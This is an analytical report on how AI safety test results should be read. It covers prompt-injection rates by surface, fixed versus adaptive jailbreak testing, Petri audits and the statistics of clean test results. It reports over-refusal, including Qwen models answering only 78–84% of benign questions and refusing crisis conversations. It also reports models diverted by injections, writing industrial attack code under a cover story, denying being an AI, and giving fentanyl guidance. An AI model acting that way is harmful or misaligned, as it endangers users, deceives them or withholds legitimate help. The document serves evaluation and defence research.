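| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, probably because Astra was already careful without it. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rate in everyday work is likely to be lower than 3.0%. An everyday rate of 3.0% would be a serious problem for an agent with access to a company's accounts.

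### Prompt injection by surface and number of attempts

Prompt injection can reach an agent through any material it reads, so developers test each setting, or "surface", separately. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks over time. Anthropic tested browsing with attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 test environments.

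The table gives results for Opus 5 with thinking on. The fourth column, calculated with the formula above, shows how many scenarios would have broken if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

| Surface and attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Expected from an even spread | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
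|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 27 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 9 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 40 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The failures were unevenly spread across scenarios. On computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. Attacks succeeded about once in every 13 tries in that scenario and never in the other 13 scenarios. On coding, the average success rate was almost the same, but attacks succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. A card that published only the average would make these two surfaces look equally safe.

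The safeguards also depend on what the agent is used for. For coding and computer use, Anthropic added probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions. For browsing, it also added a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Together, these greatly reduced the differences between models. Without them, Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the 129 browser environments and Sonnet 5 in nine, but with them neither failed in any.

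Small differences in the number of broken scenarios may be due to chance. When Anthropic switched on the probes for Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers seldom know exactly how an agent is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But the coding test was less demanding of Opus 5 in one respect, because Shade had been trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the newer ones. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have found more weaknesses.

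Anthropic and OpenAI also report results from Gray Swan's indirect prompt-injection benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks from public competitions. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

| Card and attack set | Model | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards |
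|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Off |
| Anthropic, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Off |
| Anthropic, 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | On |
| OpenAI, 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Not stated |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets differ by seven points, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's set includes attacks from a later competition, and the test conditions may have differed too. GPT-5.6 Sol is still a rough common reference, since its rate was ten times that of Opus 5 on one set and about three times that of Astra on the other. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to divert than Astra, though testing both models on the same attacks would give much better evidence.

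The benchmark also shows that attacks succeeded more easily in some scenarios than in others. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If a single attempt's chance of success had been the same in every scenario, the second figure would have been about 38%.

OpenAI's internal result for Astra uses yet another unit, the individual query. OpenAI used GPT-Red's automated tests to measure the share of queries in which the model resisted an indirect injection, one hidden in outside material. This share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI doesn't state whether safeguards were on. If the attacker's early, exploratory tries count as queries, the failure rate would understate how often its finished attacks work.

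Direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, now succeed much less often. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) highlighted the higher failure rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

An indirect attacker can use one malicious web page to attack many agents, rather than targeting the same agent repeatedly, so the number of attempts may depend on how popular the page is. At an average failure rate of 0.21%, a page read by 10,000 agents would divert about 21 of them. The actual number could be zero or several thousand, because the rate for that page may be very different from the average.

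## Fixed prompts and adaptive testing compared on the same models

When testers test the same model with a fixed set of prompts and then with an adaptive attacker, the two results can differ by tens of percentage points. The table shows the main differences between the methods.

| | Fixed prompts | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input | The testers, before the test begins | A person or an attacking model, during the test |
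| Does the input respond to the model? | No | Yes, each attempt can build on the last answer |
| Breadth of harms | Wide, since every category gets its share of prompts | Often narrow, since effort goes to whatever looks weak |
| Unit of trial | One prompt and one answer | An attempt, a conversation, or a goal with an attempt budget |
| Repeatability | High, since testers can rerun the same prompts | Low, unless testers keep the same attacker and settings |
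| Cost | Computing time and a grader | Skilled people, or many model calls for each goal |
| Claim it can support | This version fails less often than the last one on these prompts | This attacker, with this budget, did or did not find a way through |

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In May 2026, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a large comparison of the two methods. It covered 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. The models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the answers. Each model had about 97 of these conversations, with an average of 4.8 attacks in each.

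The table gives the attack success rates of nine of the models, so lower figures are better.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
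| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The other six models (four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%. All 15 models are older than Opus 5 and Astra.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-worst result on single prompts but the best in conversations. A buyer worried mainly about persistent attackers could therefore choose poorly by relying on single-prompt scores.

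The Grok result is the easiest to interpret because Cisco changed only the reasoning setting and kept the prompts and procedure the same. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn attack success rate and cut the single-prompt rate by about 30%, which is good evidence that the setting itself matters. A customer who turns reasoning off to save time or money may not know that this makes the model less safe.

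Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five broad strategies. Average success rates across all the models ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so success depended much more on the model than on the strategy.

### How far to trust the gap

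The Amazon results are odd because extra turns shouldn't make a goal harder to reach. An attacker who can hold a conversation could open it with any of the single prompts. The fall of 26 to 35 points must therefore have another cause, most likely that the two sets of attacks had different goals.

Cisco's team built its prompt sets partly from prompts with high success rates, and many of the single prompts already used a trick such as impersonation or light rewording. The models did worst on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice in the single prompts, and on subjects such as murder in the conversations. The two tests therefore differed in subject matter and wording as well as in the attacker's freedom to adapt. A model that is easily tricked into swearing but refuses to discuss murder would do better in the conversations than on the single prompts.

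The unit of trial also changed. Cisco counted successful attacks, while Anthropic, in its own multi-turn tests, counts a whole conversation as failed if it contains one bad answer. If all the conversations were the same length, Claude Opus 4.5's 11.16% attack success rate could mean that anywhere from about 11% to 54% of them contained a successful attack, depending on how the successes were spread across conversations.

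Attacks in the same conversation aren't independent, since a model that has given in once may do so again, but Cisco calculated its margins of error as if they were. In the worst case, the roughly 466 attacks on each model would count as only 97 independent trials, and the margins would be about 2.2 times wider. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would then be somewhere between 16% and 33%, still far above 2.74%. But the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.53%) would mean very little.

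Conley and Chang took the pass and fail labels from Cisco's data and did not regrade the answers. Grading errors matter most for the low failure rates. Claude Opus 4.5's 2.19% represents 44 failed prompts, and if the grader wrongly failed 1% of good answers, about 20 of those 44 would be errors. The claim that its failure rate rose fivefold is therefore less reliable than the claim that it rose by several percentage points.

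The tests also left out the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, in Help Net Security, quotes Amy Chang as saying that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That seems right, but the reduction can be large. Opus 5 failed about a third as many of Anthropic's test conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai, where it has safety instructions, as it did on the API.

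Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its post about the study, it argues that companies need protection outside the model and mentions its own product, Cisco AI Defense. Cisco also suggests that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results tends to be wider for developers that publicly emphasise capability. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results, since the multi-turn rate was 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and about 12% for its smaller versions, Mini and Nano.

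An outside test supports part of Cisco's ranking. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI asked models to persuade people of harmful positions. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all the requests, even on mass murder and torture, while Claude Opus 4.5 complied with fewer than 10%. This makes it less likely that Gemini did poorly only because of Cisco's prompts or grading.

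Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule would flag eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which did much better in conversations, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold. A large gap can be a sign that one of the scores may be misleading, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### The same requests with different attackers

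A cleaner comparison would keep the requests and graders the same and change only the attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) came close to this with 7,826 harmful requests and three Anthropic models.

The least flexible attack put each request into six ready-made disguises. In the second, an attacking model reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any answers. In the third, a tree search, the attacker tried several wordings, read the answers, and developed the most promising wordings. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four considered harmful.

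| Attack | Adapts to answers? | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the last is the share of requests for which the search succeeded. This difference in measurement explains little of the gap. Fixed disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if each success had involved a different request, they would have succeeded on only 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for the tree search.

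But rewording can help an attacker even without adaptation. Against Fable 5.1, one rewording worked almost as often as the full search. Testers could save those reworded prompts as a fixed set, which would be much harder than a set of blunt requests. Some of the weakness of fixed tests therefore comes from crude or familiar wording, which better prompts could correct.

Adaptive attacks are also harder to grade, because an attacker that revises prompts to raise a score will exploit the scorer's mistakes as well as the model's. Franco tried another method on Opus 4.8, in which an attacker repeatedly revised a prompt under the guidance of an automatic scorer. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the scorer had flagged, which reduced the success rate from about 49% to 7.66%.

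In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used a system they built at Microsoft Research to compare fixed and adaptive testing. One arm replayed a fixed set of test cases. In the other, a language model adapted the cases to new settings and used earlier results to decide what to try next. Adaptive testing found more failures, and more serious ones on average, in every model with a fixed baseline. The same was true for agents using simulated tools.

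The system first covers every risk category, then runs more of its tests where the model has failed. It chooses between categories partly by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing a limited number of trials. The method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each category, draws one value at random from each range, and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with few tests has a wide range, so the system still tests it sometimes.

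As Zhang and colleagues point out, the adaptive failure rate therefore can't estimate how often users will see a failure. Suppose a model fails 20% of tests in one of ten categories and none in the others. A fixed set with equal numbers of prompts in each category would give a failure rate of 2%. An adaptive tester who ran half their tests in the weak category would report at least 10% for the same model.

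The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is even larger for defences added to models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes recent defences that let through almost no attacks in fixed tests but more than 90% when the attackers adapted.

### Petri audits and system cards

Outsiders can also audit a model that already has a system card and compare the results. Independent researchers did this with Petri, Anthropic's open-source audit tool. They divided the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour into 205 testable rules. For each rule, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as investigator and tested the model in a scenario of up to 30 turns. The researchers ran similar tests based on OpenAI's published rules.

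According to its card, Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one of Anthropic's tests. In a Petri conversation that presented the work as security training, the same model wrote about 600 lines of working attack code for industrial control systems. The results are compatible because the investigator had several turns to build a plausible cover story. But a reader of the card might have taken the 100% refusal rate to mean that the model would reliably refuse such work.

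The comparison also exposed failures outside the usual categories of harmful requests, which a battery of dangerous questions would have missed. Opus 4.6 broke the constitution in seven of 238 scenarios. In four of them, it denied being an AI because a company's instructions had given it a human identity.

The cards also reported failures that the audit missed. Petri found no case in which Opus 4.6 broke one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic's card describes a case in which the model recognised that a chemical product was fentanyl and still gave detailed guidance on making it. Unlike the audit, the cards covered prompt injection and work through a graphical interface.

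The researchers then used another tool, SURF, which repeatedly searches for single prompts that trigger a particular fault. Of the 106 violations that SURF found in Sonnet 4.6, 72% involved made-up facts or figures. The researchers had not identified this as a major problem from Petri's long conversations, and Anthropic had reported progress on hallucination in its model card. SURF shows that a single-turn test can be adaptive, a possibility that Cisco's comparison left out. Some failures may be easier to find by trying thousands of short prompts than by holding a few hundred long conversations.

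The audit is weak evidence about small differences between models. The researchers usually ran one scenario per rule, and Claude models both played the investigator and reviewed the suspected violations. GPT-5.2 broke OpenAI's rules in 14 of 197 scenarios at low reasoning and 7 at medium. The difference is in the same direction as Cisco's Grok result, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of it.

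### Anthropic's criticism of single prompts and refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it did better on tests "someone built". Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its abilities. The harm need not be intended. For example, a wrong answer to a user who asks for the right dose of a drug could be dangerous.

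One of the paper's examples is a romance scam in which, according to Business Standard, the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together the questions can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore recommends testing with simulated users and grading the whole conversation, failing it if any answer is inappropriate.

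That rule is sensible if a single bad answer could cause serious harm. But a developer could improve its score by shortening the conversations from ten replies to five, so the number of replies needs to appear beside the score.

The paper's other main criticism is of the refusal rate. A model that refused to discuss suicide would do very well on a test that counted refusals but would fail people who needed support. "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure," Anthropic wrote in a passage that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company wants developers to measure harmful help and needless refusals together.

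This objection is to the grading rule and applies equally to fixed and adaptive tests. A supportive answer can earn credit on a fixed set if the rubric allows it, as it does for Anthropic's harmless response rate. An adaptive test whose grader recognises only refusals would wrongly fail supportive answers, just as a fixed test with that grader would, and it would cost more to run.

Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests that establish whether a particular change altered its behaviour. Cisco's Grok comparison is close to the second kind, but its comparison between two sets of attacks is not, because too much changed at once.

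Anthropic's advice favours the testing methods it already uses, but those methods also produced some of its least flattering results, including Opus 5's score in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Public rankings are starting to include attacks as well as plain requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of common adversarial techniques. The score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

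The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so refusal is a more reasonable measure than it would be for ambiguous requests. But the list includes self-harm, the subject Anthropic used to show that refusing can be wrong. The index also combines the tests in one score, so two models could tie even if one was much weaker against attacks. Readers would need the separate results to see the kind of gap that Cisco found.

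### Safety scores and general ability

Researchers doubted safety benchmarks before these comparisons. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with measures of their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

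According to Conley and Chang's summary of Ren and colleagues' analysis, models' scores for resisting fixed attacks correlated closely with their general ability, while scores for resisting dynamic attacks correlated with it much less. If that is still true, a better score on a fixed set is weaker evidence of a developer's safety work than an equal improvement against an adaptive attacker.

A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates with ability. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The finding mainly weakens claims about why the score improved. It is also more than two years old, and developers have since changed both their models and their safety training.

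Cisco's data fit the finding in one respect, since the less capable GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.4. Their training may have included better safeguards, or they may have been less able to follow a long manipulation and produce something harmful. The attack success rates alone can't separate these explanations.

### Why fixed sets are still needed

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the model. On the two attack types that Franco ran against all three Anthropic models, the attack success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, which may have been more skilful, so the higher rate may not mean that the update made the model less safe. Replaying the fixed disguises would have given a comparison unaffected by the change of attacker, but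 Franco did not run them on Fable 5.1.

A poor attacker can make a model look safer than it is. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes attacking models that drift from their goal during long conversations. Others refuse to write the attack, and the model under test gets credit for resisting an attempt it never received. Zhang and colleagues found that different pairings of attacker and grader uncovered different failures. A developer that changes the attacker or the grader between releases can't safely treat the two results as a trend.

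Cost limits how much an adaptive test can cover. Franco abandoned the prompt-revising attack on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive, and completed it for only 27 of the 55 types of harm on Fable 5. The six fixed disguises covered every request for both models tested with them.

Fixed sets are also well suited to measuring over-refusal. Cisco's comparison reports only attack success, so it can't show whether a resistant model also refuses legitimate requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test prompts, found a strong rank correlation between safety scores and over-refusal (0.836, where 1 is a perfect match). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the benign questions.

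The quality of fixed sets varies greatly, however. *SSP-Bench* compared how models ranked on several older sets with how they ranked on its new prompts. On a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated, one set scored 0.68 and another scored slightly below zero. A developer that relies on a single old set could learn little about how its models handle new prompts.

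Adaptive testing can produce better fixed prompts. Zhang and colleagues record the source of every adapted test, the model's response and the grader's reasons, so testers can check a failure and rerun the test on later versions of the model.

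## What a test with no failures shows

Some tests in system cards end with no failures. With its safeguards on, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser environments, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in another test. But a model that fails on one request in 1,000 would still get through 150 of them without a mistake 86% of the time. A clean result can only show that the failure rate is unlikely to be above some level, and that level depends mainly on the number of independent prompts.

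### The highest failure rate that fits a clean result

Suppose a model fails on a share p of some kind of request, and testers draw n prompts of that kind at random. The chance of passing one prompt is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is:

(1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which its chance has fallen to 5%, and call that value the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

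upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Zero failures in 520 prompts give an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one in 174. Zero in 2,100 give 0.14%, or one in 701. For the 150 coding requests, the bound is 2.0%. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test alone can't show that. At the 0.57% bound, a product that received a million requests like those in the 520-prompt test would fail on about 5,700 of them.

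Medicine uses the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a subgroup, n is the number of patients in it. If 520 prompts cover ten categories equally and none produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% for the whole set but 5.6% for any one category, because only 52 prompts test that category.

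The usual way of calculating error bars doesn't work for a perfect score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers print a standard error beside every result. For a test scored pass or fail, with a pass rate s on n questions, it is:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If OpenAI's extremism score of 90.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from 53 conversations, its margin would be about eight percentage points. But at a score of 100%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The formula is an approximation for large samples and is unreliable when failures are very rare or absent. The exact bound above doesn't have this problem.

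The calculation can also start from a failure rate that would worry the developer. Kaur (2026) does this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for eight public test sets, including AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. On the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, it would pass all of them 12% of the time. A test would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

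### Why a clean result is better evidence about common harms

In a single-author preprint, Kaur of APIsec Research Labs argues against both taking clean results at face value and dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations predict the same result.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of some kind of request, and the model passes all 520 test prompts. The chance of this result is 0.5% if the failure rate is 1%, and 7.4% if the failure rate is 0.5%. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. The developer multiplies their prior odds that the model has the higher rate by this ratio. If they thought the two rates equally likely before the test, the chance that the model has the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%.

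The table repeats the calculation for rarer failures, always with 520 prompts and even odds at the start.

| Failure rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance of a clean result at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the higher rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

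If a model often produced a harm, 520 answers would probably include it, so finding none is evidence that the harm is not common. The developer learns almost nothing about whether the harm is rare or absent, because the model would probably pass in either case.

The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer. To divide the odds by a factor F when the lower rate is half the higher rate p, a test needs approximately:

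n = 2 × ln(F) ÷ p

| What a clean result should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

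Kaur bases the choice of row on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, a developer should release only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, that means using the last row. AdvBench alone has more than half the prompts that row requires for a harm with a 1% rate, but for a rate of 0.01% it would need to be about 177 times as large.

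Kaur concludes that, for rates above about 0.13%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. When the higher of the two rates being compared is 1%, even a single failure favours the lower one, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. One failure divides the odds of the higher rate by about seven, and no failures divide them by about 14. For very rare harms, a single failure is stronger evidence because it roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result hardly changes them. One confirmed failure still shows that a dangerous answer is possible.

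With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for a harm rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any kind of weapons request is that rare, since nobody has good estimates of these rates. The limit is also an assumption, and a developer with cheap automated tests could exceed it. But even a grader that wrongly flagged only one good answer in 1,000 would report about 100 failures in 100,000 prompts.

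Testers may be able to learn more by making rare failures more likely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers the chance that a given prompt will produce a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling usually finds no harmful answers from a well-trained model, so the lower bound on that chance is zero. The proposed method steers the model towards harmful text as it writes, but still calculates a rigorous lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer without steering. This could show that a risk is real without waiting for a failure to occur by chance. The tester needs control over how the model generates text, which customers of a commercial model seldom have.

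### Comparing two models takes more prompts

A test can be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's failure rate but too small to show that another model's rate is lower. If a new model halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the expected number of failures on 520 prompts falls from about five to between two and three, a difference that chance alone often produces.

Kaur calculates that a developer would need 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, or 4,670 if the test also looks for a decline. AdvBench would detect the halving 22.6% of the time, and the largest of the eight sets 59.3%. These percentages depend on Kaur's assumed failure rates, which come from sparse published estimates and which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative". If harm occurred in 8% of answers, half of the eight sets would be large enough.

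Kaur treats the two models' results as separate samples, which wastes information if both models answered the same prompts. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Some prompts are hard for every model, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. In the best case, where the other model fails on every prompt that the safer model fails on, pairing the results would cut Kaur's 3,679 prompts to about 1,200.

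Comparing two models on the same prompts doesn't make up for a very small number of failures. If one model failed on eight of 328 prompts and its successor failed on four of the same eight, the developer could report that the failure rate had halved, even though the models differed on only four prompts. If the models were equally safe, all four differences would favour the same model by chance one time in eight.

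For ordinary ability tests, where scores are further from 100%, Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference reliably. Many published comparisons report smaller differences. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

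### Related prompts and repeated answers

Every calculation so far assumes that the prompts are independent. In practice, many prompts are rewordings or translations of one another, or come from the same template. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

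design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree. If results within a family agree no more than results from different families, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If they always agree, ρ is 1 and a whole family counts as a single prompt. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

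Even a weak correlation between prompts in the same family matters when the families are large. With 25 prompts per family and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the rule of three raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends publishing the ordinary bound beside one from a model that accounts for the families directly.

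Miller measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. One test had 2,500 mathematics questions, made by translating 250 questions into different languages. Allowing for the translations almost doubled the standard error, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. Safety prompts may be more or less closely related than these, but the mathematics result is a good reason not to count seven translations of a harmful request as seven separate tests.

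Repeated answers to the same prompt may not be independent, so they can add less evidence than answers to new prompts. Opus 5's refusal rate of 89.00% on malicious coding requests comes from 61 requests, each run ten times. The margin of error is between about 2.5 points, if all 610 runs were independent, and about eight points, if the model always refused or always complied with a given request, since there would then really be only 61 results.

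Repeating each prompt is still useful because it reduces the error from the model's own variability, though not the error from the choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, getting a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two-thirds in total.

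Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows what can go wrong when a developer doesn't specify what it counted. Testers gave the model 328 prompts held out of its training, and four of its responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, for which Kaur calculates an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. If they counted a prompt whenever at least one of its answers was harmful, the four prompts they counted could have produced between four and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all answers. The card also reports that the attack disrupted about half of the answers to one of the four prompts. This suggests that failures were concentrated in particular prompts, but it isn't enough to calculate the total number of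 harmful answers.

The rate per answer applies to an ordinary user who asks once, while the rate per prompt is closer to what an attacker could achieve by asking five times. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 answers would mix the two units and give the lowest possible rate, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

### When a red-teaming campaign finds nothing

When a human or automated attacker sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages are not independent. A second trial has to start again with a different tester, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and use nothing that the first attacker learned.

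Counted this way, most red-teaming has a very small n. After one unsuccessful campaign, the exact upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 95%. OpenAI hired four firms to attack Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. Even if the firms worked independently and had equal skill, the upper bound on the chance that a fifth would succeed is 53%. Thousands of hours of red-teaming, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), don't solve the small-n problem, because one person's tenth hour depends heavily on the previous nine.

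A single campaign can still provide strong evidence if it is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of models with a dangerous weakness and 10% of acceptable models. If it doesn't succeed, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. Someone who started from even odds would now put the chance of a dangerous weakness at 10%, and at about 1% if a second, independent campaign also didn't succeed. A fixed test that compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence as the first campaign.

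A high attack success rate is not enough to make an attacker's later failure reassuring, because the attacker may succeed almost as often against acceptable models. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, failing to break a model reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by only a third. Five such failures reduce the odds less than one failure of the more selective campaign. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

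To find out how often a campaign detects a real weakness, testers need a positive control, a model known to have that weakness. They run the same procedure on the control and count how often it finds the weakness. If the procedure usually misses it, finding nothing in the new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the weakness. Similarly, when a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

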